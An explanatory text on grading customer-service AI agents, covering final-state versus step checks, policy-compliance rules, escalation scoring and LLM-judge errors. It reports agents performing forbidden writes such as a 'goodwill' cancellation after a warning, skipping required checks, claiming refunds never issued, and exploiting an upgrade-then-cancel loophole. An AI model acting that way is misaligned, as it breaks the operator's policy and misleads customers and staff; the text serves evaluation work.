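Comparing only the final state lets an agent reach it by any route, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that this overlooks how the agent got there. Requiring the exact sequence of calls in the answer key is usually worse. It would fail an agent that finds an order by the customer's email address when the answer key uses the order number, even though either works.

It is worth checking the steps an agent took, as well as the outcome, when the policy requires a particular step, such as getting the customer's agreement before changing a record. The same is true when the harm doesn't show in the final records, as when an agent reads another customer's address, or when the agent could have been right by luck. An agent that orders a red bottle without checking the stock may pass the test because the bottle happens to be available, then fail with the next customer.

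In these cases, the scenario should state which steps are required, which must come before others, and which are forbidden, and leave the rest open. The older benchmark ToolSandbox does this with milestones and forbidden events, according to the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

### The executable test in CARE

The Chinese company Meituan combines outcome and path in a test for the agent that handles complaints about its food deliveries in seven regions. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that retrains the agent on its own mistakes and tests each new version on the same 559 simulated cases. An episode passes only if it meets three conditions:

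pass = all required steps taken **and** no prohibited action **and** required final state reached

Suppose a customer says an order never arrived, but the records show it as delivered. The agent must look up the order before saying anything about its status. It must not promise compensation that the policy doesn't allow or report an action that never ran. The required final state depends on the policy for disputed deliveries. The test accepts any legitimate route, but the episode fails if the evidence is missing.

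Only a program called the system simulator can change the records, and only when the agent or customer takes a valid action or a scheduled event falls due. Telling the customer that a refund has been issued therefore doesn't create one. The customer reacts to the "delivered" status only after the agent mentions it or a card on the screen shows it, so an agent that never looks up the order may never reach the difficult part of the case. Nobody in the conversation sees the pass conditions.

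Tone and language quality don't affect the result. In a separate inspection, a language model judges every decision in the same episodes. The two scores can differ considerably. After its first round of training, Meituan's model passed 93.0% of cases, up from 79.0% for the untrained model, but the share of episodes with a confirmed error rose from 5.59% to 6.42%. Another version handed customers to a human in its first turn, so it did little that could be wrong, with errors in only 1.88% of episodes, but it passed just 15.1% of cases.

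When an agent repeats a request, the simulator doesn't apply the same change again. If the production tools would apply it again, an agent that retries carelessly will look safer in the test than it is.

### One exchange, three failures

In all three episodes below, the agent looks up the order, quotes the extra $3.20, gets a yes from the customer and says the exchange is done.

- **Wrong item:** the agent exchanges the small bottle instead of the large one.
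- **No call:** the agent never calls the exchange tool.
- **Exchanged twice:** the first call times out although the exchange went through. The agent tries again without checking, and the shop prepares two red bottles.

| Check | Wrong item | No call | Exchanged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | Fail | Fail | Fail, if the second exchange leaves a record |
| Required information ("3.20") | Pass | Pass | Pass |
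| Write expected? | Pass (correct action) | Fail (missed action) | Pass (correct action) |
| Expected call with the right arguments | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Number of exchanges that took effect | Pass (one) | Fail (none) | Fail (two) |
| Claim of an exchange matched to a call | Pass, unless it compares the items | Fail | Pass |

The lookup check would pass all three episodes, since the agent read the order each time.

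Whether state comparison catches the double exchange depends on the tool. In τ-bench's shop, an order can be exchanged only once, so the tool would reject the second call and the final records would be correct. CARE's simulator would ignore the repeat, with the same result. If the shop's real tool has no such protection, the team should also flag the repeated call in the log. If the agent notices the duplicate and cancels it, the final records may look right even though the warehouse has already packed a second bottle. The team would need a ledger of every change to detect this.

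For this scenario, state comparison and a count from the ledger would together catch all three failures. Matching claims to calls catches no other failures here, but it shows that the customer left believing a bottle was on its way. It also needs no answer key, so a team can keep using it on live conversations after release.

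## Scoring policy compliance

An agent can leave every record correct and still break the policy. Suppose a customer says they booked a flight this morning and want to cancel it, and the agent cancels without opening the reservation. If the customer is telling the truth, the booking is under 24 hours old and the policy allows the cancellation, so the final database is correct and a state comparison passes the episode. But the agent would have done the same for someone who made that claim and had actually booked last week. Yao and colleagues' airline policy requires the agent to make sure the rules apply before it calls the tool, so skipping the lookup is itself a violation.

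Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often six models did this on the corrected airline tasks. In 8–17% of the episodes that contained a write, the agent reached the right final state but had skipped a check that the policy required. Their method starts from each write and looks backwards:

1. A program called ToolGuard turns the policy into code that decides whether a given write is permitted.
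2. The grader runs that code on each write in a stored episode and notes which records the code needs to look up.
3. It searches the earlier part of the episode for the same lookup, or for another one that returned the same information.
4. If it finds neither, it reports a hidden violation.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 gave results that exactly matched one researcher's labels on about 400 episodes. But when GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the code, more than half of the reported violations were false, because the code missed lookups the agent had made. For one agent, the measured violation rate rose from 7% of all episodes to 17%.

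Some skipped checks also matter more than others. Agents most often skipped checking the new flight's status before changing flights, and Rabinovich and colleagues had themselves added the tool for that check to the benchmark. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted writes instead of episodes. In the episodes that a standard agent passed, 25.4% of airline writes, 47.6% of shop writes and no telecom writes lacked a required lookup. Because the rates differ so much within one family of benchmarks, a company has to measure the rate on its own policy.

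### Sorting the clauses

Before writing any checks, it helps to sort the policy's clauses by the evidence that would reveal a violation.

| Kind of clause | Example from the airline | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a write | After 24 hours, an economy ticket needs insurance and a covered reason | The booking record just before the write |
| Order of steps | Get the user ID, reservation number and reason before cancelling | The sequence of messages and tool calls |
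| Limit on an amount | A delay certificate is worth $50 per passenger | The amount in the call and the passengers on the booking |
| What the agent may promise | Refunds arrive in five to seven business days | The agent's messages |
| Matter of judgement | Only a customer who complains about a delay can get a certificate | The whole conversation |

A single sentence of the policy can contain several kinds of rule, and each needs its own check. The sentence about delay certificates limits who qualifies, requires the agent to confirm the facts first, sets the amount, and makes the certificate depend on whether the customer complained.

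Checks that look at one tool call at a time miss many violations. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as getting consent, summarising a change or reading a record first. Agents do break such rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that checks tool calls before they run. On τ²-bench, it stopped 338 writes that the customer hadn't confirmed and another 411 calls that came too early, mostly before the agent had verified the customer's identity or read the record.

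Code can check the order of tool calls by searching the log. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules as logical formulas. One requires every cancellation to come after a call confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of that reservation. Another requires the refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, so an agent that guessed the amount would fail even if the guess was correct.

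He and colleagues have a language model draft the rules, then go through the policy clause by clause to check that each clause about writes has at least one rule if it can be tested from the log. This matters because a compliance score covers only the rules that someone has written. Their agents had no violations, but a monitor blocked every call that broke a rule, so the result can't show whether the rules left out a clause.

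### One clause as a check

As a check on the tool log, the airline's cancellation clause, with its four alternative conditions, might look like this:

```
for each successful call to cancel_reservation:
    booking = the database record just before this call
    age     = time of this call - time of purchase

    permitted = age <= 24 hours
                or the airline cancelled a flight in the booking
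                or booking.cabin is "business"
                or (booking has insurance
                    and the customer's reason is health or weather)

    informed  = an earlier read returned this booking's details

    if the customer has flown any part:  report "trip already begun"
    if not permitted:                    report "forbidden write"
    if not informed:                     report "unchecked write"
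```

If the agent cancels Dana's ticket 25 hours after purchase, the check reports a forbidden write. In the partner scenario, the ticket is 23 hours old and cancelling it is correct. But if the agent cancels it without verifying the time of purchase Dana gave, the check reports an unchecked write, even though the database matches the expected one.

The check has to use the record from just before the call, because the later record shows only a cancelled booking. The team can recover the earlier record by replaying the log up to that point. The policy leaves open what happens at exactly 24 hours. The check settles this with `<=`, whereas the sample code from Rabinovich and colleagues uses `<`. The customer's reason isn't in the tool call. In a simulated test, the check can take the reason from the brief, as long as the simulated customer has stuck to it. In a live conversation, a person or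 a language model has to find the reason in the messages.

### When the tool accepts a forbidden call

Because `cancel_reservation` doesn't check the cancellation rules, a forbidden cancellation of Dana's ticket would leave no error in the log. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call this a silent violation. A state comparison can catch it if the answer key is right, but will miss a hidden violation, which leaves the correct final state.

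In 78% of the failures of a gpt-4o-mini airline agent, the final database was wrong and no tool had returned an error. In some of these cases, the agent may have booked the wrong flight without breaking a policy, so 78% isn't the rate of policy violations. But a team watching for tool errors would have missed most of the failures. In the online shop, the tools block most forbidden changes, so extra checks added little.

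Reddy and colleagues put four checks between the agent and its tools, and each check could refuse a write. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another check was right in only 5% of its refusals. If a team used that check as a grader, about 19 of every 20 violations it reported would be false.

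In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had a language model turn the whole airline policy into 16 rules, which blocked any write that broke one of them. They ran each of the 50 tasks twice.

| Qwen3-235B agent, 100 episodes | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 39% | 54% |
| Episodes with a write outside the answer key | 54 | 35 |
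| Writes that broke one of the rules | 26 | 0 |

The gain of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points, and the drop of 19 points in episodes with a wrong write has an interval of 8 to 30. As the 35 remaining episodes show, these rules can't catch an agent that chooses the wrong flight or passenger in a write the policy would otherwise permit, so a compliance check can't replace a check on the outcome.

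The rules had no clear effect on a smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Without the rules, it attempted a forbidden write in only 7 of 200 episodes, so the rules had little to prevent.

In another version of the experiment, the program blocked a forbidden call the first time and warned the agent, then let the call through if the agent repeated it. Agents repeated nine such calls, and eight of those still broke a rule. One customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't meet the policy and cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture". The agent evidently knew the rule, so testing only whether agents know the policy could miss this kind of failure.

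The same rules can also grade finished episodes. Zhang, Kweon and Han applied them to stored gpt-4.1-mini episodes in which the agent should have changed nothing. The rules flagged 21 of the 29 episodes with a wrong write and none of the 51 without one.

However, a language model may translate the same policy into different rules each time. The rules in these experiments, after a round of corrections, accepted all 49 writes in the answer keys. A new set of rules generated from the same policy document rejected 10 of them. The rules can be tested by running them on the answer keys before scoring any agent, which takes little work. If a rule rejects an expected write, either the rule or the key is wrong.

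### Upgrading a ticket to cancel it

A single line of a check can decide a disputed case, as in one airline scenario where a customer wants to cancel a reservation that meets none of the four conditions for cancellation. An older answer key had the agent cancel it anyway, which the policy forbids. In the version that Zhang, Kweon and Han used, the key has the agent upgrade the reservation to business class and then cancel it. An agent that does this gets full credit, and none of the 16 rules flags a violation, because the booking is in business class when it is cancelled.

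*GRADUS* (2026), which generates practice tasks, treats this route as something for agents to learn. In one task, the customer has an uninsured economy booking, and the intended solution is to upgrade it to business for $100 and then cancel it. The policy, read literally, allows each step, since any reservation can change cabin and business flights can be cancelled.

Cao lists the point as unsettled because "business flight" could also mean a flight the customer originally booked in business class. This narrower reading fits the rule's purpose better. If anyone can make an economy ticket refundable by paying for an upgrade, the restriction on economy tickets has little effect, and the customer may even get the price of the upgrade back.

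The pseudocode above follows the permissive reading, since it checks the cabin just before the cancellation. Checking the cabin at the time of purchase would follow the strict one. Until the policy's owner chooses between them, the check should label these episodes separately instead of passing or failing them. It should also record who suggested the upgrade, because an airline might accept an agent that carries out a customer's request but object to one that suggests the workaround to every customer.

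### Auditing stored conversations

A team that has stored thousands of episodes may need to recheck them when a policy changes or an incident raises a question that nobody had considered. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks stored episodes against them. When a language model does the checking, it usually has to reread every conversation for each new rule.

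*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) tests a cheaper method. One model reads each episode once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did, including the amounts, record numbers and results. This model sees no policy and is told not to judge. Later, a second model receives the ledger and one rule, and gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

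On 300 τ-bench episodes, checking seven rules took about 13,500 tokens per episode with a ledger and 29,700 by rereading the conversation. The ledger saved tokens overall when there were two or more rules to check. It was also no less accurate, as measured by AUC, the chance that a violating episode gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one (0.5 is guessing). For rules in everyday language that didn't name a tool, the ledger's AUC was 0.15 higher than that of the same model rereading the conversation.

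But these rules were much simpler than a real cancellation clause. Most prohibited a single action, such as completing any cancellation, so the test doesn't show that a ledger would keep the purchase time and insurance status that the 24-hour rule depends on. For prohibitions like these, fixed code that extracted the tool calls did better than the ledger. A larger model rereading the conversation also did better than the ledger on rules that required counting orders or adding up charges.

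A team could reasonably use ledgers to find suspicious episodes and then check those episodes against the full logs. It should keep the full logs, because the ledgers sometimes left out evidence from long tool results and message content. For some clauses, the exact wording of a message is the only evidence.

### When words alone break the policy

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

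Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision is narrow, partly because Air Canada hadn't supplied the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

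The chatbot caused this loss with a single false statement. In a simulated test of the same conversation, the expected outcome would involve no database writes, so the agent would pass both a state comparison and a check on writes. The scenario has to specify what the customer must learn, that Air Canada doesn't accept applications after travel. It should also specify what the agent must not promise.

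The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. A grader should likewise fail an agent that gives a wrong answer, even if the answer links to the right one.

### What is left to an LLM judge

Code can check most conditions on writes, the order of tool calls and the amounts in them. An LLM judge has to check policy clauses that depend on what a message means. Searching for set phrases such as "yes" is a poor substitute, because a customer may agree by writing "go ahead", or may write "yes, but what about my bags?" without agreeing to anything.

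Kang and colleagues had a language model approve or block each write that an airline agent proposed. On tasks that required a write, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs when the model could read the conversation. When they removed the customer's and agent's messages from the model's input, the agent succeeded in none of the 104 runs, because the model could no longer distinguish legitimate writes from forbidden ones.

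Even for these clauses, code can find the relevant facts so that the judge only has to answer a narrow question. This is safer than asking the judge whether the whole episode was compliant, which people often disagree about too.

| Clause | What code finds | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Get an explicit yes before a booking change | The write and the messages before it | Did the customer agree to this change after seeing its details? |
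| Insurance covers health and weather | Whether the booking has insurance | Does the reason the customer gave count? |
| Offer a delay certificate only after a complaint | The delay, the customer's status and the amount | Did the customer complain about the delay? |
| State the fare class and refund rules with every quote | Each message that contains a price | Did the agent state both, and correctly? |
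| Promise only what the policy allows | The clauses on the subject | Did the agent promise anything more? |

The fourth clause comes from the policy of the flight-booking agent in *PROBE*, and the others from the τ-bench airline.

When scoring consent, the judge should see only the conversation before the write, since a customer's "yes, thanks" after a cancellation doesn't authorise it. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to a model that reviews an agent's actions, judging each action only on what the agent could have known at that point. When scoring promises, the judge needs every message the agent sent, because the customer may have acted on a false statement before the agent corrected it.

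## Scoring escalation to a human

An agent that fails to escalate when a customer needs a human leaves the problem unsolved and may make it worse. Escalating a problem the agent should have solved itself takes up staff time and makes the customer wait. If the agent escalates too late, the company still pays for the human, and the customer has already lost patience.

A test has to count missed and needless escalations separately, because an agent can easily avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. It could transfer every customer to avoid missed escalations, or none to avoid needless ones.

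### Labelling the scenarios

The team can label scenarios only if the policy makes clear when to escalate. The usual grounds are:

- The policy reserves the decision for staff, such as a refund above the agent's limit.
- The agent's tools can't do what the customer needs.
- A mistake could do serious harm, for example if someone may be trying to steal an account.
- The customer is distressed.
- The customer asks for a human.

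τ-bench's airline policy recognises only the limits of the agent's tools, so a company that borrows its layout has to add the other grounds itself.

Each scenario then gets one of three labels: the agent must escalate, must not escalate, or may do either. The label must also specify when in the conversation it starts to apply. The address example below assumes a policy that lets the agent offer its own help once.

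| Situation | Label | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has flown the first leg and wants to cancel the rest | Must escalate | Once the agent has read the booking |
| Dana wants a refund on her 25-hour-old ticket | Must not escalate | Throughout |
| Someone fails the security check but insists the account is theirs | Must escalate | After the failed check |
| Customer wants a human to change their address | Either, then must escalate | Either after one request, must after a second |
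| Bereaved customer calmly asks about baggage | Either | Throughout |

The label "either" is for cases where the policy lets the agent choose whether to transfer the customer. The grader leaves these cases out of both error counts but still scores the outcome if the agent keeps the customer, or the handover if it transfers them. When a customer makes several requests, each needs its own label, because the agent may have to change an address itself before transferring a claim for compensation.

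Some reasons to escalate arise only during the conversation, so the grader has to look for them there. In one of the tests for automated graders in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), the agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds new information doesn't count as a repeat. The 286 test dialogues are split almost equally among the four combinations of whether escalation was due and whether the agent escalated.

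A grader that always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time on this test. GPT-5.4-nano reached 56% accuracy when it applied the whole rule at once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% and GPT-5.5 reached 89%. Mazza and Levi's system split the rule into narrow questions for a small model and used code for the rest. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy to 82%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% with the same approach.

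An agent's own mistakes may also make a transfer to a human necessary. Jiang and colleagues describe a customer of Meituan's delivery service who had paid for a dessert order that the merchant never confirmed. The agent looked up an old order from a different merchant, kept returning to it after the customer corrected the mistake, and then transferred the customer to a human without checking the right order. By then, a transfer was probably the best option left. The grader should accept such a transfer but record the mistake that led to it, so that the score doesn't overstate the agent's performance.

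### Grading the timing

For *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) had experts read 7,500 dialogues from the shopping site Taobao and mark the messages at which a chatbot should hand over to a human. The experts marked requests for a human, unsatisfactory answers and negative emotions, and sometimes repeated messages. They agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

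Liu and colleagues also proposed a score that gives partial credit for a near miss. If the agent transfers the customer *d* messages away from the right point, the score is

exp(−d² / 2T²),

where T is the tolerance in messages. With T = 2, a transfer one message early or late scores 0.88 and a transfer two messages off scores 0.61. To penalise lateness more than earliness, the team chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 and multiplies T² by (1 − λ) for late transfers and (1 + λ) for early ones. With λ = 0.5, a transfer two messages late scores 0.37 and one two messages early scores 0.72. The agent scores 0 if it never makes a necessary transfer or makes one when none was due.

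The score uses the suitable point nearest to the transfer, so a late transfer can still score well when a conversation has several such points. In one dialogue, the chatbot gave a long, unhelpful answer in message 7, and the customer was confused in message 9 and asked for a human in message 12. The experts marked all three messages as suitable points. A transfer at message 12 would get full marks, although it was due five messages earlier. A test of lateness should therefore measure from the first suitable point.

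A field experiment on Alibaba's site Taobao suggests that late transfers are hard to recover from. In August 2024, an AI agent handled some of the site's standard requests while human workers supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) matched 11,069 of these chats with similar ones that humans had handled from the start. The table compares the two sets of chats. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

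| Why a human took over | Share of chats | Duration | Rating out of 5 | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Supervisor stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
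| No human took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear difference |

The transfers for frustration tended to come late in the chat. Workers who took over these chats replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to offer solutions than in other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention would help. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't assign the timing of transfers at random, and frustrated customers may give low ratings however soon a human arrives.

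In a simulated test, the team can vary when the customer gets frustrated. They might instruct the simulated customer to express doubt after one unhelpful answer and complain angrily after a second. The team can then define the right time to escalate as the period between the doubt and the angry complaint. The grader records whether the agent escalated before, during or after that period, or not at all.

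### Grading the handover

A well-timed transfer can still go badly if the human has to start again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a handover include the original request word for word, what the agent has done and tried, why it is escalating, the saved state of the work, and a suggested next step that is clearly labelled as a suggestion. For the half-flown trip, the written part might read:

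> The customer asked, "Cancel my flight home on Friday and refund it." They flew the outbound leg on 12 May, and I can't cancel a trip that has already begun. I have made no changes and promised no refund. I suggest checking whether the unused leg has any refund value.

Code can compare the flight details and the claim of "no changes" with the log. An LLM judge or a person has to check whether the agent promised a refund. False statements about completed work deserve the heaviest penalty, because a staff member who reads that a refund has gone through won't issue one.

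A member of staff can receive the information about a case without understanding it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at three commercial products, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce. They pass on the conversation history or a summary, but don't check whether the member of staff has understood the case. A team can check this on a sample of episodes by showing staff only the handover and asking what the customer wants, what the agent has done and promised, and what remains to be done.

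### Counting both errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 episodes with a clear label, and 100 of them need a human. The agent escalates 150 episodes, 80 of which need a human.

| | Agent escalated | Agent kept the customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human not needed | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The agent escalates 80 of the 100 episodes that need a human (80%), and 80 of its 150 escalations are correct (53%). It keeps the other 85% of episodes, but that rate doesn't measure whether it escalated the right ones. Another agent could also escalate 150 episodes and keep 85%, but be correct in only 40 of its escalations. It would miss 60 customers who needed a human and transfer 110 who didn't.

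The share of escalations that are right also depends on the mix of scenarios. If half the 1,000 episodes needed a human and the agent's error rates stayed the same, it would make 400 right escalations and about 39 needless ones, so 91% of its escalations would be right instead of 53%. A team that has added extra escalation cases to its test should weight the results to match real traffic before reporting this share.

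The grader also has to be very accurate. A grader that was wrong in 11% of episodes, as GPT-5.5 was on Mazza and Levi's dialogues, would give about 110 wrong verdicts, more than the 90 errors the agent in the table makes.

### When a human is worth the cost

The balance between the errors depends on their costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule: escalate when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a human. If a mistake costs $60 and a human costs $6, the break-even point is

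6 / 60 = 10%.

The agent should escalate once its chance of making a mistake exceeds 10%. If a mistake would cost $600, the threshold falls to 1%, so a company needs different thresholds for seat requests and suspected account thefts.

The rule assumes that the human handles every case correctly. If staff would mishandle 3% of the same cases, escalating would cost $6 + 0.03 × $60 = $7.80, and the threshold would rise to 13%.

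To apply the same prices to the whole test, suppose each missed escalation leads to a $60 mistake and the agent correctly handles the other episodes it keeps.

| Agent | Cost of humans | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the example | $900 | $1,200 | $2,100 |
| Always escalates | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Never escalates | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Escalates only when needed | $600 | $0 | $600 |

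Language models don't follow this rule reliably. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, along with evidence of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, even though both models are from the same family. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

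Telling a model the costs of mistakes and escalations helped more when the model also reasoned more. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 64.7% of cases, rising to 75.8% when the prompt stated the costs and 87.1% when the model also did more reasoning. These were small models making one-off predictions, so the figures may not apply to a current customer-service agent, but a team can measure its own agent's threshold for escalating in a similar way.

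To find out which requests the agent should escalate, the team can remove the transfer tool, run each type of request many times and measure how often the agent fails. At the prices above, if the agent fails in 15% of runs for a type of request, that type should go to a human. The team can then restore the tool and check whether the agent escalates those requests. These labels are valid only for the agent tested, since a better agent may be able to handle the same requests itself. The team should store them separately from labels based on the policy.

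### The agent that transferred everyone

Training can make an agent escalate far too often. Jiang and colleagues started with a version of Meituan's agent that passed 95.2% of simulated cases and trained it on a few hundred corrections of its own mistakes. They used direct preference optimization, which here trained the model to prefer the corrected decision over its original one. The resulting version transferred customers to a human in its first turn and passed only 15.1% of cases.

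The collapsed version looked slightly better on the inspection alone than the version Meituan later deployed, with errors in 1.88% of episodes against 1.97%. Meituan was not misled because its release score averages the pass rate with the share of episodes in which the inspection confirmed no error. The collapsed version scored 56.6 and the deployed one 96.1. Jiang and colleagues blame the collapse on training with so few fixed examples. The deployed version learned from the same corrections by a different method and passed 94.1% of cases.

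A team can check its escalation scoring by running a dummy agent that transfers every customer immediately. The agent should pass only the scenarios where an immediate transfer is acceptable. If it passes any others, their labels or pass conditions need fixing.

### Satisfaction and self-service

Companies often judge a deployed AI agent by customer satisfaction and by its self-service rate, the share of sessions it completes without a human. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, an account of Nubank's agents, that the two usually trade off. An agent can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to humans and keeping the easy ones.

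Nubank measures customer satisfaction using the transactional net promoter score (tNPS), the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors in a survey after the conversation. Suppose 80% of an agent's customers have easy requests and give it a tNPS of 60, while the other 20% have hard requests and give it −20. Its overall score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−20) = 44. If it transfers all the hard requests, its score rises to 60 and its self-service rate falls by 20 percentage points, although it serves the remaining customers no better.

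The customers it transfers may be better off. If they give the human staff a tNPS of 10, the score across all customers rises from 44 to 50, a much smaller gain than the agent's own 16 points. To compare two agents fairly, a company should therefore include every customer who started with each agent, whoever finished the conversation, and report the self-service rate alongside the score. A better agent can improve both measures, as Nubank's card-delivery agent did in a live test.

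A high self-service rate can also be misleading if customers give up because they can't reach anyone. Repeat contacts help reveal this. They are also a useful check on satisfaction ratings, which aren't enough on their own. In Alibaba's experiment, customers who stayed with the AI agent gave much lower ratings than those served by humans, but were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

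### Legal rights to a human

Some companies are legally required to give customers access to a human. California's AB 578, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to food delivery platforms. According to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, a trade article in Contact Center Pipeline, customers must be able to reach a human representative when automation can't resolve their issue. A platform covered by the law needs test scenarios in which the agent fails to resolve the issue, labeled "must escalate" regardless of the cost rule.

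A broader California bill, AB 1609, would require large private businesses to provide timely access to human customer service and disclose their use of chatbots, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The committee considered the bill on 30 June 2026.

EU law gave consumers no general right to demand human contact when dealing with a chatbot, according to the *Digital Fairness Act Series* on the legal blog Inside Privacy, written before the European Commission's planned proposal for that act. But the law already required businesses to give consumers traditional ways to contact them, such as a postal address and telephone number, so a chatbot couldn't be the only channel.

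## Errors that LLM judges make

A company with a live agent has no answer key for its real conversations, so it often relies on an LLM judge to decide whether each one went well. Im tested how good a substitute such a judge is, by running agents through 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks and scoring every episode with four graders:

- state comparison, using the benchmark's answer keys
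- an LLM judge, gpt-4.1-mini, which read the conversation and tool calls but had neither the answer key nor the policy
- the same judge with the policy
- the simple write check, which compares whether the agent should have changed a record with whether it did.

### Repeatable but wrong

The judge without the policy graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them. But it agreed with state comparison on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed state comparison, and failed only 17 of the episodes that passed it.

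High repeatability is easy to achieve. A program that passed every episode would agree with itself 100% of the time, and the counts imply that Im's judge passed 95.6% of episodes. Even a grader that passed a random 95.6% of episodes each time would agree with itself about 92% of the time. A majority vote over several readings wouldn't have helped much, because the judge nearly always repeated its mistakes.

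State comparison makes mistakes too, so Im also compared the graders with labels that two people gave to 120 of the 2,160 episodes, weighted to represent the full set. The small judge matched the people's labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 58.4% of the time. A grader that passed every episode would have matched them 56.8% of the time.

Im reports each grader's errors as shares of all episodes, but the share of wrong episodes that a grader catches is more useful and can be derived from those figures. Passing every episode would be right 56.8% of the time, so 43.2% of episodes were wrong. The small judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes, so it caught the remaining 3.3 percentage points, or about 8% of the wrong episodes (3.3 / 43.2). The same calculation gives the rest of this table, none of which Im reports directly.

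| Grader | Wrong episodes it caught | Correct episodes it failed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 8% | 3% |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 13% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 100% | 74% |
| Write check | 50% | 3% |
| State comparison | 84% | 20% |

A judge like the one in the first row is almost useless for comparing agents. It passed about 97% of the correct episodes and 92% of the wrong ones. If a new version of the agent raised the true success rate by 20 percentage points and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge's pass rate would rise by less than one point.

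### Forbidden writes and stricter judges

The labelled sample contained 11 episodes in which the agent changed a record when it should have refused, as in the forbidden flight cancellation. The small judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im suspected that the evidence had been cut from the judge's input, because the program that prepared it shortened long tool results and removed the middle of long conversations. Of the 120 episodes, 57 were over the length limit. But with the full text, the judge still passed 10 of the 11, or all 11 when it also had the policy.

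A larger model of the same generation, gpt-4.1, passed 9 of the 11 without the policy and 10 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, passed 6 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect, up from 11 without it. The policy made this judge stricter but no better at telling correct episodes from incorrect ones, and its overall accuracy on task correctness fell from 73.7% to 58.0%.

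The write check, which looks for exactly this error, caught all 11. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, and the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more of the wrong episodes but also failed many more correct ones, which the write check rarely did.

### No grader beat "compliant"

Policy compliance was even harder to judge. Im's four main graders matched the human labels 59.5–67.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy matched them 46.0% of the time. Answering "compliant" for every episode would have matched them 68.8% of the time. That approach catches no violations, so a grader with similar accuracy could still be more useful. But a team can't assume a judge's compliance score is accurate if the judge is right less often than a fixed answer.

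The two annotators also had trouble with this question. At first they agreed on 65.0% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.317. They met to settle what should count as compliant, then independently labelled all the episodes again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.306.

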